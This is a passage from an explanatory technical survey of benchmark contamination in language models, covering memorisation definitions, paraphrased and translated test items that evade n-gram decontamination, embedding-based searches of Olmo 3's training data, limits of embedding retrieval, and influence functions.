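Liu and colleagues found no creative generalisation, by which they mean completions that go beyond reconstructing neighbouring texts or continuing a recognisable pattern. But their experiment was not well suited to finding any, because every sequence they tested came from a document that an earlier model had memorised, and the largest model had 2.8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The result shows that near-duplicates and patterns explain these completions, but not what larger models can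 produce without them.

*Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) repeated the exact-removal test on a version of OLMo 2, an earlier model from the Allen Institute for AI. They deleted 1,000 memorised sequences and trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens. The model still completed 74.4% of the deleted sequences. Many of the memorised texts were software licences and other boilerplate. The share may have been higher than in the original experiment because the corpus was six times as large and so probably contained more near-copies of such text.

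### Why no choice of n solves the problem

Choosing a different n does not fix the definition. A large n misses the other copies of the Sixth Amendment. Filtering with n = 5 deletes nearly a third of the training data, and the model can still reproduce about 1% of the sequences.

Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned models (trained them further on a small dataset) on altered versions of a text. These versions shared no n-gram with the original, but the models could then reproduce it. Preparing such data requires the original text, and the resulting dataset contains information about that text that a string search would not detect.

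They concluded that the problem is the definition's reliance on the text alone, rather than the choice of n or the use of n-grams to measure similarity. The definition omits other information that reaches the model during training, for example through how someone selected or processed the data. They suggest that membership tests should consider groups of similar sequences instead of single ones.

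*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) counts a sequence as a member if some training sequence of the same length lies within a chosen distance ε of it. With a suitable ε, the other copies of the Sixth Amendment would count. The definition still uses only the text, so Liu and colleagues' objection applies to it too. A free paraphrase would also fall outside any small ε.

### How much an altered copy counts

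In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) measured how much near-duplicates help a model memorise a text, compared with exact copies. They generated passages of 100 tokens and continued training small models on data that included the passages and altered copies of them. They measured memorisation by how well a model's token probabilities distinguished these passages from similar ones it had not seen. They then calculated how many exact copies would have had the same effect as the altered ones.

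For GPT-Neo, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, a 100-token copy with 10 tokens replaced counted for 0.65 of an exact copy, and one with 50 replaced counted for 0.19. Developers often remove repeated passages of at least 50 tokens from training data, but that filter would miss most such copies.

Each paraphrase contributed between 0.13 and 0.34 as much to memorisation as an exact copy, depending on which language model wrote it. Paraphrases that kept more of the original wording contributed more. A copy with 15 tokens replaced at random, which garbles the meaning, contributed 0.43 as much. Memorisation in these models therefore depended mainly on shared wording and much less on shared meaning, although larger models might behave differently.

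Altered copies are also common. Shilov and colleagues examined SlimPajama, a corpus whose makers had already removed near-identical documents. They chose passages that still had about 1,000 exact copies. They estimated from 5% of the data that each passage had about 4,000 more copies that differed by at most 14 edits. Wikipedia's articles on French communes, for instance, follow nearly the same template. Most passages in a corpus have far fewer copies.

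These results concern a model's ability to recognise or reproduce a passage. A model can answer a test question correctly without being able to reproduce its wording. Training on paraphrases of test questions could therefore raise test scores a lot even if it adds little to memorisation.

### Training on paraphrased test items

In *What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?*, a set of conference slides about the deletion experiment, Liu (2025) asks whether a paraphrase or a Chinese translation of a text should count as the text. A 2023 experiment gives a good reason to count both for benchmarks.

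In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), Yang, Chiang and colleagues used a strong language model such as GPT-4 to reword test items. If a string search still flagged a reworded item, they had the model try again. In one GSM8K problem, "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day", and the question is what she earns from the eggs she doesn't use. In the reworded version, the ducks "produce 16 eggs each day". The two versions have the same numbers and the same answer, but they share at most four words in a row.

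The researchers then trained models on the reworded items and tested them on the originals. The table shows the scores of the models with 13 billion parameters, which are Llama 2 for MMLU and GSM8K, and its programming version, CodeLlama, for HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python tasks.

| Benchmark | Before | After training on reworded items | After training on translated items |
|---|---|---|---|
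| MMLU | 54.8 | 85.9 | 80.9 (Chinese) |
| HumanEval | 36.0 | 81.1 | 48.2 (C, another programming language) |
| GSM8K | 28.7 | 95.3 | not reported |

Training on the reworded items brought these models roughly level with GPT-4, the leading model of the time, which scored 67.0 on HumanEval. When the researchers ran a 10-gram overlap search on samples of the reworded and translated items from MMLU and HumanEval, it flagged none of them. Someone who saw only the scores and that search result could have concluded that a small model had acquired GPT-4's abilities.

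The Llama 2 models trained on the reworded MMLU items 16 times, which would not happen by accident, so their scores show what such data can do when it is repeated heavily. To find out whether reworded items also occur naturally, Yang and colleagues searched public training sets. For each test item, they picked the most similar training items and asked GPT-4 whether any was a rewording.

| Training set | Benchmark | Test items with a rewording |
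|---|---|---|
| The Stack (4 GB sample) | HumanEval | 31 of 164 (18.9%) |
| StarCoder-Data (2.4 GB sample) | HumanEval | 26 of 164 (15.9%) |
| CodeAlpaca | HumanEval | 21 of 164 (12.8%) |
| RedPajama (16 GB sample) | HumanEval | 14 of 164 (8.5%) |
| MATHInstruct | MATH | 769 of 5,000 (15.4%) |
| MATH's own training set | MATH | 79 of 5,000 (1.6%) |
| FLAN (one part) | MMLU | 76 of 14,042 (0.5%) |

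The first, second and fourth rows come from small samples, so the full corpora probably contain rewordings of more HumanEval tasks. Not all of the matches are leaks from the benchmark. One HumanEval task, adding up the numbers from 1 to n, is an early exercise in many programming courses. CodeAlpaca, a set of examples that an OpenAI model wrote, contains the same exercise but solves it with a loop instead of the benchmark's one-line solution. A MATH test question asks how many three-digit integers are multiples of 11, and a question in MATH's training set asks how many 3-digit numbers are "divisible by 11". A model trained on these items has been exposed to the task, whether or not anybody copied them.

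With code, researchers can compare what two programs do as well as how they look. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) ran functions written by models and compared their behaviour with that of functions in the training data, which revealed matches that a text comparison had missed. The text comparison could also suggest memorisation where there was none. A 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 completed 1.6% of the Python functions in one dataset nearly word for word, but the reference model did the same for 1.2%. Many of the functions were apparently predictable enough for a model to complete without having memorised them.

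### Test items in other languages

A developer who searches the training data for an English test question will not find its Spanish translation, but a model that reads both languages might still learn the answer from the translation. Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, translated the test sets of three benchmarks into seven languages. They continued training two models, each time on one benchmark in one language, and then tested them in English. The table shows the English scores of LLaMA3-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters.

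| Test items added to training | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | MathQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8 | 60.8 | 42.0 |
| English originals | 98.0 | 91.6 | 97.8 |
| Spanish | 80.6 | 73.3 | 94.0 |
| Italian | 79.9 | 79.9 | 93.1 |
| French | 79.2 | 74.9 | 95.1 |
| Chinese | 71.1 | 56.2 | 86.6 |
| Korean | 68.1 | 46.2 | 81.7 |
| Japanese | 66.2 | 66.3 | 84.1 |
| German | 65.3 | 61.2 | 88.2 |

Every translation raised the MMLU score, though German raised it by only 1.4 points. The gains on MathQA, a set of mathematics problems, were much larger. A translated mathematics problem keeps its numbers, which may have helped the model connect the two versions.

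Training on the Chinese and Korean translations lowered LLaMA3-8B's score on ARC-Challenge, the school science test. Qwen1.5-7B's score fell with five of the seven translations. Yao and colleagues suggest that the cause was poor translation, since LLaMA3-8B had produced the translations itself. They also observe that European languages generally helped more than Asian ones, perhaps because they share more word pieces with English.

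Arabic and English use different scripts, so they share few word pieces. Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, fine-tuned four small models on English training questions, with or without Arabic translations of the test items. With all the translations included, English MMLU scores rose in every model:

- Mistral, with 7 billion parameters, went from 57.7% to 69.0%.
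- Llama 3.2, with 1 billion, went from 33.2% to 43.1%.
- Gemma 3, with 1 billion, went from 22.0% to 28.4%.
- Qwen 3, with 1.7 billion, went from 55.3% to 58.1%.

Two tests that look for signs of contamination in the model's own English output mostly failed to detect the exposure.

Some of the improvement may have come from general practice with exam questions, because the study did not train comparison models on Arabic questions from outside the test. Gemma's score, for example, began below the 25% expected from random guessing and ended just above it. Results were mixed on XQuAD, a reading test that supplies the passage containing the answer, and Mistral's score fell sharply. Training on translated test items is more likely to help when the model has to recall an answer than when it can find the answer in a passage.

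### How many copies it takes

In the experiments on paraphrase and translation, the models trained intensively on the test items shortly before the test. A few copies scattered through pretraining have much less effect. Bordt and Pawelczyk inserted questions from seven benchmarks, with their correct answers, into the same training run in which they deleted memorised text. Four copies of a question raised accuracy by about one percentage point, and 144 copies raised it by 19. When they inserted the questions only during an early part of training, the model later lost much of the accuracy it had gained.

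*Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reports a similar pattern for MATH. Models with up to ten copies of the test set in their pretraining data scored close to models with none, while those with about a hundred copies reached the highest possible scores. However, even the most contaminated models did no better than uncontaminated ones on two modified versions of the test, because they had memorised the solutions without learning to solve the problems.

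Reworded test items may teach a model more than exact copies do. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model on semantic duplicates of some MuSR problems. Its accuracy on other MuSR problems, which it had not seen in any form, was 11.4 percentage points higher than after fine-tuning on clean data. Exact copies brought almost no gain on those unseen problems. In two Qwen models, though, exact copies helped about as much as semantic duplicates, so the advantage of rewording is not consistent. If it does hold for some models, a developer who removes only exact copies will leave in the data that do more to build the ability.

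## Searching training data by meaning

Researchers compare embeddings to find equivalents of a test item that string matching misses, such as "Two numbers add up to 25 and differ by 11". SoftMatcha 2 uses embeddings of single words. A search by meaning embeds whole passages and looks for training passages close to the test item.

### Embeddings and cosine similarity

An embedding model is a neural network that converts a passage into an embedding, a fixed-length list of typically between several hundred and 4,096 numbers. Developers usually train it on pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and a passage that answers it. Training moves the embeddings of each pair closer together and those of unrelated texts farther apart.

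For two embeddings a and b with d numbers each, the cosine similarity is

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a_d b_d) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

where ‖a‖ is the length of a, or √(a₁² + a₂² + … + a_d²). If we picture each embedding as an arrow, this is the cosine of the angle between the arrows. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Take a = (2, 1, 0), b = (4, 2, 1) and c = (0, 1, 3). The similarity of a and b is 10 / (2.24 × 4.58) = 0.98, and the similarity of a and c is 1 / (2.24 × 3.16) = 0.14. So b is close to a, although it is about twice as long, and c is not.

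*Confounders in Instance Variation for the Analysis of Data Contamination* (Mehrbakhsh, Garigliotti and colleagues, 2024) describes how searches for contamination moved from matching strings to comparing embeddings. Two passages with high similarity aren't necessarily equivalent, because they may only share a topic, so researchers came to use embeddings only to pick out candidates. The more effective searches then used a strong language model to judge whether any of the closest passages was too similar to the test item, as Yang and colleagues did with GPT-4.

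### How the search of Olmo 3's data worked

Spiesberger and colleagues applied the same two steps to about 260 GB of text from Olmo 3's training data, compared with 155 GB in the largest earlier study in their survey. The text consisted of the 1% sample of pretraining and midtraining data, drawn so that each source kept its share of the total, and all the post-training data for one version of the model. They left out the data for the long-document stage.

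They cut the text into about 350 million passages of 50 to 2,048 tokens and computed an embedding for each with llama-embed-nemotron-8B, which ranked second on a public leaderboard at the time. They then calculated the cosine similarity between every test item and every passage. For the pretraining data, they searched separately for the text of each MBPP exercise and for its solution, since web pages often contain code without a description.

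For MBPP and CodeForces, the researchers kept the most similar 0.1% of passages in each of the five datasets, then took either the closest 100 or a random 100 for each test item. They used Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, to judge each pair of passage and test item, and the larger Gemini 3 Pro to recheck the pairs that Flash accepted. For MuSR and ZebraLogic, they read the top matches themselves.

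The judge classified fewer than 1% of pairs as duplicates when their cosine similarity was below about 0.35. The share rose steeply between 0.4 and 0.7, and above 0.8 it was 60% to 85%. No cutoff cleanly separates duplicates from other pairs. A cutoff of 0.8 would discard many real duplicates and still include a fair number of passages that only look related.

### What the search found

Every MBPP task had at least one semantic duplicate among the passages that the judge read, and for 90% of the tasks the closest passage was a duplicate. Duplicates turned up in all five datasets. CodeForces problems are longer and harder, and the closest passage was a duplicate for only 28.4% of them. The share of CodeForces problems with at least one duplicate reached 75.9% within the 100 closest passages and was still rising, so a deeper search would probably have found duplicates for more problems. Easier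 CodeForces problems were more likely to have a duplicate.

One of the MBPP duplicates is short enough to show in full:

| | MBPP exercise | Passage in the pretraining data |
|---|---|---|
| Description | "Write a function to find the volume of a sphere." | None |
| Language | Python | C |
| Calculation | `(4/3) * math.pi * r * r * r` | `(4/3) * M_PI * pow(x, 3)` |

The two calculations share little apart from the fraction, so a string search for the exercise would not find the C function. The function also returns only three quarters of the correct volume, because integer division in C makes 4/3 equal 1. A model trained on the function would still have been exposed to the formula.

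A passage with a wrong solution can count as a duplicate because the judge's instructions for MBPP were to compare the tasks and ignore any code. Some CodeForces duplicates also contain wrong solutions. One restates a problem about two players who take turns eating cakes, then gives a program that doesn't count the first cake and so would print 2 for an example whose stated answer is 3. Such a passage gives a model the problem without a correct solution, so a count of duplicates overstates how much correct material the data contain.

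Spiesberger and colleagues had a language model sort 2,350 of the confirmed pairs by the way the training passage differs from the test item.

| Training passage | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Different problem, same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |
| Nearly the same wording | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrase in the same language | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| More general problem | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| Opposite problem, same logic | 1.6% | 4.1% |
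| Another human language | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| Another programming language | 0.3% | 7.9% |

A minority of the matching passages are paraphrases and translations, which earlier studies of semantic duplicates concentrated on. The largest group consists of different problems that need the same algorithm. Most of these are probably not copies of the benchmark in any form, since programmers use the same few hundred techniques.

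The paper also estimates how common duplicates are. About 40% of the passages sampled from the top 0.1% for an MBPP task were duplicates of it, or 4 in every 10,000 training examples. This rate can't be right for the whole corpus unless many passages count for several tasks, because duplicates of the 257 tasks would then make up a tenth of all the text. The rate is more believable for the instruction examples, which contain many short Python exercises, and the researchers used it to choose how many duplicates to include when they trained models on them.

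### What published decontamination methods would have removed

Spiesberger and colleagues tested several of developers' usual filters on the confirmed duplicates. The table gives the share each filter would have removed.

| Method | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (shared 50-character string) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3 (shared 13-gram) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3 | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.78% | 0.04% |
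| MinHash with 13-grams | 0.09% | 0.00% |
| Detector of copied code | not run | 0.21% |
| Code embeddings with a cutoff of 0.8 | not run | 0.20% |
| All combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

No single filter removed more than about 6.5% of the duplicates, and all of them combined left 89% of the CodeForces duplicates and more than 99% of the MBPP ones. The filters would have done somewhat better on raw data, because the Olmo team had already decontaminated its corpus and may have removed the most obvious copies.

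The code embeddings did no better than string matching, although they are supposed to capture meaning. An embedding filter with a cutoff as high as 0.8 catches little beyond close copies. A lower cutoff would remove a lot of ordinary code unless a judge checked each candidate first.

The researchers surveyed how nine model releases described their decontamination. Eight described only string matching. The ninth, Google's report on Gemini 2.5, mentions a semantic method but doesn't explain it.

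### What a systematic search would require

Olmo 3's training data clearly contain equivalents of many test items. Showing that the data contain no equivalent of a particular item takes much more work, and first requires deciding what counts as equivalent.

Spiesberger and colleagues' definition requires that learning to solve the training item be enough to solve the test item, but people can still disagree about which pairs meet it. One MBPP exercise asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any part of a binary string. The search matched it with a training example that finds the largest sum of any run of numbers in a list. The second method solves the first problem if you replace each 0 with +1 and each 1 with −1, but a solver has to notice that. For CodeForces, the standard was looser because the judge was told to also count problems that share a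 key insight. Requiring the passage alone to be enough would probably give a figure below 75.9%. An even looser standard, such as counting any program that uses recursion, would bring the figure close to 100% and make it nearly meaningless.

**The whole corpus.** The cost of searching everything follows from the study's own figures. Embedding 260 GB took about two days on eight H100s, which are Nvidia chips for AI, or 16 chip-days. The post-training data, which the study covered completely, come to 3.08 + 0.81 + 0.48 = 4.4 GB. The remaining 255.6 GB were the 1% sample, so the full pretraining and midtraining data should be about 25.6 TB. Embedding them would take

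16 × (255.6 / 260) × 100 ≈ 1,570 chip-days

This would take 197 days on eight chips, or about 38 hours on a thousand. At $2 to $3 per chip per hour, it would cost roughly $75,000 to $115,000, which is a lot for an academic group but very little for a company that trains such models.

The paper lists the pretraining data at 6.0 TB, which doesn't fit these numbers, since 1% of that would be only 60 GB. The 6.0 probably means trillions of tokens. 25.6 TB would then be 4.3 bytes per token, which is normal for English text.

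The embeddings also take a lot of space to store. If each one consists of 4,096 two-byte numbers, the embeddings for the full corpus would fill about 290 TB, or 11 times as much space as the text. A researcher with a fixed list of test items could avoid storing them by comparing each embedding with the list and then deleting that embedding, but would have to embed the corpus again for every new question.

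Searching the full data would also give the judge more passages to check. A duplicate that ranks 100th in a 1% sample would rank around 10,000th in the full data, because there would be about a hundred times as many closer passages. To search as thoroughly as before, the judge would have to check 10,000 passages instead of 100 for each task in each of the two sampled datasets, or about five million pairs for the 257 MBPP tasks. Spiesberger and colleagues trained two smaller open models on Gemini's verdicts to make judging cheaper, but on pairs held back from training, one recognised 84% of the CodeForces duplicates and the other 89% of the MBPP duplicates.

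**What a sample can exclude.** Setting (1 − r)^n, the chance that a search misses all n copies, to 5% and solving for n gives the number of copies that an empty result excludes with 95% confidence:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − r)

With a 1% sample and a perfect judge, r is 0.01 and n is about 298, so an empty result rules out only the presence of about 298 or more copies. If the judge misses 30.4% of the duplicates it is shown, r falls to 0.00696 and n rises to about 429. The table gives n for larger samples.

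| Share of the corpus searched | Perfect judge | Judge that misses 30.4% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 429 |
| 10% | 29 | 42 |
| 50% | 5 | 8 |
| 100% | 1 | 3 |

A few hundred copies of a question in the training data can raise a model's accuracy. In Bordt and Pawelczyk's experiment, 144 copies raised it by 19 percentage points. Their corpus was about a thirtieth the size of Olmo 3's, so the same number of copies would probably have less effect on Olmo 3.

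**Known recall.** The table assumes that every duplicate in the sample ranks high enough for the judge to see it. If only half of them do, the 429 becomes about 860. Nobody has measured this share for Olmo 3. In an earlier version of the study, *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) cited the ZebraLogic items as a sign that the search was sensitive, but nearly all of those were exact copies, which are the easiest kind to find. A better test would be to write several hundred duplicates of different kinds, add them to the corpus and count how many the search finds.

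The calculation also treats each miss as independent, but misses tend to come in groups. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) reports that common embedding models have predictable blind spots for particular people, places and things. If a model has a blind spot for one kind of problem, the search could miss a thousand examples of it as easily as one.

Gemini 3 Flash, the judge, accepted at least 96% of the hand-labelled pairs that stated the same task. When the training problem was more general than the test item, it missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs and 16.5% of the MBPP pairs. The CodeForces figure is uncertain because it comes from seven misses among 23 problems. The true rate could easily be anywhere from 15% to 50%.

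**Other languages and formats.** The search used a multilingual embedding model and found some duplicates in other languages, such as a Python snippet that sorts a dictionary by value and has a comment in Chinese. Only 1.0% to 1.6% of the pairs were between different human languages. Such duplicates may be rare in Olmo 3's data, or the search may be bad at finding them, and telling which would take a recall test for each language. If a model also trains on images, audio or video, the search would need to cover those too, since a photographed textbook page can teach the same method as a typed one. Some training material isn't in any dataset, because software generates it during reinforcement learning.

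### Limits of embeddings

A judge only reads what the embedding model ranks highly, and no embedding model can rank everything correctly. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved a limit that depends on the number of values in an embedding. Take n documents and a query that should return k of them, with all embeddings scaled to length 1. The query succeeds with margin γ if each of the k documents scores at least 2γ higher than every other document. If some query succeeds for every possible set of k documents, then

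(number of sets of k documents) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d

where d is the number of values in each embedding. The proof is a packing argument. Queries that return different sets must be at least 2γ apart, so balls of radius γ around them don't overlap. All these balls fit inside a larger ball of radius 1 + γ, which has room for at most (1 + 1/γ)^d of them.

With γ = 0.1 and 10 billion documents, embeddings need at least 809 values to return every set of 100 documents, and at least 7,137 to return every set of 1,000. The largest embeddings in common research use have about 4,096. The limits are tighter in practice. Weller and colleagues adjusted embeddings directly, without a language model, and added documents until the embeddings could no longer return every pair. They extrapolated from small cases that 4,096 values are enough for about 250 million documents, which is fewer than the 350 million passages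 in the 1% sample of Olmo 3's data.

However, a search for contamination only needs to find the duplicates of a few hundred test items, not every possible set of passages, and the theorem doesn't identify which sets can't be retrieved. To show that the problem can arise with simple queries, Weller and colleagues built LIMIT, a dataset of 50,000 short profiles that list what people like. Each query asks who likes a certain thing, and two profiles are correct. Leading embedding models struggled to find even 20% of the correct profiles in their first hundred results. In a version with 46 profiles, the best embedding model found fewer than 60% in its first two results. Gemini 2.5 Pro read the same 46 profiles and answered all 1,000 queries correctly. A model judge can therefore recognise matches that embeddings rank too low, but only if the search passes those matches to the judge.

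Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* that the number of values in an embedding rarely limits searches. They kept the documents' embeddings fixed and calculated, for each query, an embedding that would retrieve the right documents. This reached at least 95% recall on nearly all of the 20 datasets they tested. The embeddings that trained models produced for the same queries rarely exceeded 50% recall and often stayed below 25%. Further training helped mainly on the queries it included, but every test item in a contamination search is a new query. On the BRIGHT benchmark, one model's recall reached 98.2% on its training queries and only 24.5% on new ones.

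*BRIGHT*, a benchmark by Su, Yen and colleagues, contains 1,385 queries whose relevant documents are hard to recognise from wording or topic. Some parts of it closely resemble a search for semantic duplicates. According to their conference slides, the right results for a programming problem are solved problems that use the same algorithm, and the right results for a mathematics olympiad problem are solved problems that use the same technique.

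Scores on BRIGHT run from 0 to 100 and are higher when the relevant documents appear nearer the top of the first ten results. BM25, a standard word-matching method, scores 14.5. *Learning to Retrieve via Reinforcement Learning in Embedding Space* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) lists embedding models built for such queries at 24.4 to 28.9, and the best one in *A Survey of Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) reaches 38.1. Systems that add reasoning steps do about as well as that model. *RICE-PO* (2026) reports 37.2 for one of the strongest, and the top entry on the benchmark's leaderboard, from June 2025, scores 40.3.

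These scores suggest that the search of Olmo 3's data missed many duplicates, because 63% of the confirmed CodeForces pairs were different problems with the same algorithm, the kind of match embedding models are worst at finding. The true share of CodeForces problems with a duplicate is therefore probably well above 75.9% by the judge's standard. The same weakness makes the null result for MuSR less convincing. The closest passages to its murder mysteries had a similarity of only about 0.4, which we would expect if there were no duplicates, but also if the duplicates were puzzles with the same logic and a completely different story.

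Some systems improve the search by giving each text many embeddings, roughly one per word, instead of one for the whole passage. Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) proved in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* that for some tasks a single embedding would have to be exponentially large, while a set of embeddings can stay fairly small. Wikum and colleagues trained a model of this type that found 99.8% of the correct profiles for new queries on LIMIT. But storing many embeddings takes more space, and storage is already a problem with one embedding per passage.

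An improvement that takes less compute is to have a language model reason about the query before the search. On the BRIGHT leaderboard, GPT-4's reasoning raises BM25's score from 14.5 to 27.0. For a benchmark item, the model could name the algorithm that solves it and write a dozen problems that need the same algorithm, and the researcher could search for each. The extra searches would take little compute if the embeddings of the corpus were still on disk.

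## Which training data influence a behaviour

A search by meaning shows what the training data contain, but not what the model learned from them. A model may gain nothing from a passage that closely resembles a test item, and may learn to solve the item from text that no search would connect with it. To find out which data influence a behaviour, researchers fine-tune models on chosen texts and measure the change, or estimate each document's effect from the trained model.

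### Fine-tuning on duplicates and on similar text

After searching Olmo 3's data, Spiesberger and colleagues tested how fine-tuning on duplicates affects a model. They split each of three benchmarks in half, fine-tuned Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model on duplicates of one half, and tested it on the original items of both halves. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote step-by-step solutions for the model to imitate. For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned other copies of the model on the texts in Olmo 3's corpus that had the most similar embeddings but were not duplicates.

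The table gives accuracy in percent. In cells with two figures, the first is for the half with duplicates and the second is for the other half. Ranges cover several ways of writing the duplicates or choosing the similar texts.

| Fine-tuned on | MuSR | ZebraLogic | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.0 | 36.9 | 46.4 |
| Exact duplicates | 87.9 / 87.3 | 48.4 / 43.4 | 63.0 / 48.8 |
| Semantic duplicates | 85.7–87.5 / 86.0–87.9 | 28.0–39.2 / 28.4–36.8 | 55.1 / 53.6 |
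| Similar texts that are not duplicates | 65.3–68.6 | 22.9 | 48.8 |

On MuSR, duplicates raised accuracy by about 20 points on both halves, so the model had learned something about solving such puzzles, not just the answers to particular ones. Its score on True Detective, another set of mystery puzzles, stayed near 28%. The new skill may have been narrow, but random guessing scores about 24% on True Detective, so the test may be too hard to show a modest improvement.

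The most similar texts that were not duplicates barely helped. This is unsurprising for MuSR, since even the closest passages had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4. MBPP is a better test because the corpus contains a lot of similar code. The similar texts raised accuracy on MBPP by 2.4 points, which is within the margin of error.

Semantic duplicates do not always help. On ZebraLogic, most kinds made little difference, and the most heavily altered puzzles lowered accuracy by 8.5 to 8.9 points. Spiesberger and colleagues suspect that these puzzles and their solutions differed too much from the originals. The results are hard to interpret because about half of the test set was already in the model's reinforcement-learning data.

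On MBPP, exact copies mainly helped with the copied exercises, while semantic duplicates helped about equally with both halves of the benchmark. Semantic duplicates also raised accuracy on HumanEval, the other benchmark of short Python tasks, from 55.3% to 67.0%, but exact copies did not raise it. The reworded exercises therefore seem to have worked as programming practice, so training on them could improve a model's score on a benchmark whose items they do not duplicate.

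The 11.4-point gain described earlier, on MuSR problems that Olmo 3 had not seen, came from a separate experiment with a more realistic rate of contamination. Spiesberger and colleagues included four semantic duplicates of each item per 10,000 training examples, the rate they had estimated for MBPP. Two Qwen models trained this way scored 9.9 and 11.4 points higher than the same models fine-tuned on clean data. The Olmo 3 result is the weakest of the three. Its contaminated and clean versions scored the same after five passes through the data, and more than half of the gap after ten passes arose because the clean version got worse. The contamination rate is also realistic only for a single item. The researchers duplicated 125 items at once, so MuSR puzzles made up 5% of the examples, far more than one kind of puzzle normally would.

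### How influence functions work

Fine-tuning experiments test texts that a researcher has already picked out. Influence functions start from something the model does and rank the training documents by their estimated effect on it. They estimate how the model's output would have changed if a given document had counted slightly more in training, or had been missing. Measuring the effect of removing a document exactly would require retraining the model without it and comparing the two models, which is impractical for millions of documents.

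Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, give the influence of a training document x as

I(x) = −∇f(θ\*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ\*)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- θ\* is the list of the trained model's parameters.
- f is the quantity of interest, such as the logarithm of the probability that the model gives a certain answer.
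- L(x, θ\*) is the model's loss on the document, which is high when the model predicts its words badly.
- ∇ stands for a gradient, the list of rates at which a quantity changes as each parameter changes. The ᵀ means that we multiply two lists entry by entry and add up the results.
- H is the Hessian, a table of the second derivatives of the average loss over all the training data. It describes how strongly the rest of the data resists a change in the parameters.

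The gradient of L measures how the loss on the document changes with the parameters. Multiplying by H⁻¹ converts this into the parameter change the document would cause, taking the other training data into account. Multiplying by the gradient of f then converts the parameter change into an effect on the answer.

For example, suppose a model's only parameter is the number θ that it predicts, its training data are the numbers 2, 4 and 9, and its loss is ½(x − θ)². Training finds the average, θ\* = 5. If f is θ itself, its gradient is 1 and so is H, and the influence of the number 9 is −(5 − 9) = 4. Removing one of three items means changing its weight by −1/3, so the formula predicts that θ will fall by 4/3, to 3.67. The true average of 2 and 4 is 3. The formula correctly predicts a fall but underestimates it, because it assumes a tiny change in weight and removing a third of the data is a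 large change. With a million numbers, the error would be negligible.

Applying the formula to language models adds other sources of error. For a model with 7 billion parameters, H would have 49 billion billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. Ruis and colleagues used a method called EK-FAC, which treats the layers of the network as independent. They counted only the feed-forward parameters in each layer and treated the attention parameters, which move information between words, as fixed. The formula also assumes that training reached the best possible parameters, which it never does, so they used a modified version. They studied answers from instruction-tuned models but ignored the effect of the instruction tuning.

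Even with these shortcuts, ranking all the pretraining data for a single question would take about as much computation as pretraining. Ruis and colleagues therefore ranked a sample of 5 million documents (2.5 billion tokens) for 80 questions per model.

One study checked its estimates of influence by removing the examples ranked most influential from a fine-tuning dataset and training a 7-billion-parameter model on the rest. The model's accuracy fell significantly more than when the same number of examples were chosen at random or by a simpler comparison of gradients. This is good evidence that the rankings identify data that matter in fine-tuning. The same check would be too expensive for the pretraining of a large model, where a single document has far less effect.

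### Documents behind answers to reasoning questions

Ruis and colleagues studied two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For each model, half the questions asked for facts, such as the height of the tallest mountain. The other half required simple mathematics: two-step arithmetic, finding the slope of a line through two points, or solving a linear equation.

For factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents in 55% of cases for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. For the mathematics questions, the researchers found the answer in the top 500 twice for the smaller model and never for the larger, even when they counted answers to separate steps in separate documents. A search of other documents in the sample found the result of at least one step for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but those documents ranked below the top 500.

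The influential documents for slope questions often explained how to calculate a slope, in code or in formulas. One was a JavaScript function that computes `(y2 - y1) / (x2 - x1)` as a step towards finding the equation of a line. For the larger model, all 20 slope questions had at least one such document among their 100 most influential. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, even though the questions used different numbers. Most factual questions had no such overlap. The researchers repeated the test with questions that looked like the mathematics ones but needed no reasoning, and mostly found no correlation, so similar wording does not explain the pattern.

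These results suggest that the models learned a procedure and applied it to new numbers. If so, a search for a slope question and its answer could find nothing even though the training data contained everything the model needed. Any copy of the answer that the search did find might have had little influence on the model's answer.

The models may instead have relied on a few rare documents that contained the answers and that the sample missed. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely, because the documents that ranked highly were clearly relevant and the tasks are simple. Their evidence also concerns easy mathematics that both models could do reliably, so it may not extend to harder reasoning.

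### Stating a fact and teaching it

We might expect the documents that influence a model's predictions about a fact to be the ones that state it. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, using a model with 8 billion parameters and its entire pretraining corpus of 365 million passages. They searched for the passages that influenced the model's predictions about 5,415 facts, such as the country where a college is located.

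The TrackStar method works somewhat like embedding search, but the list of numbers representing each passage comes from its gradient. Two passages are close if training on them would change the model in similar ways, whatever they are about. Although TrackStar compresses each gradient to 65,536 numbers, the index for the corpus took up 87 terabytes.

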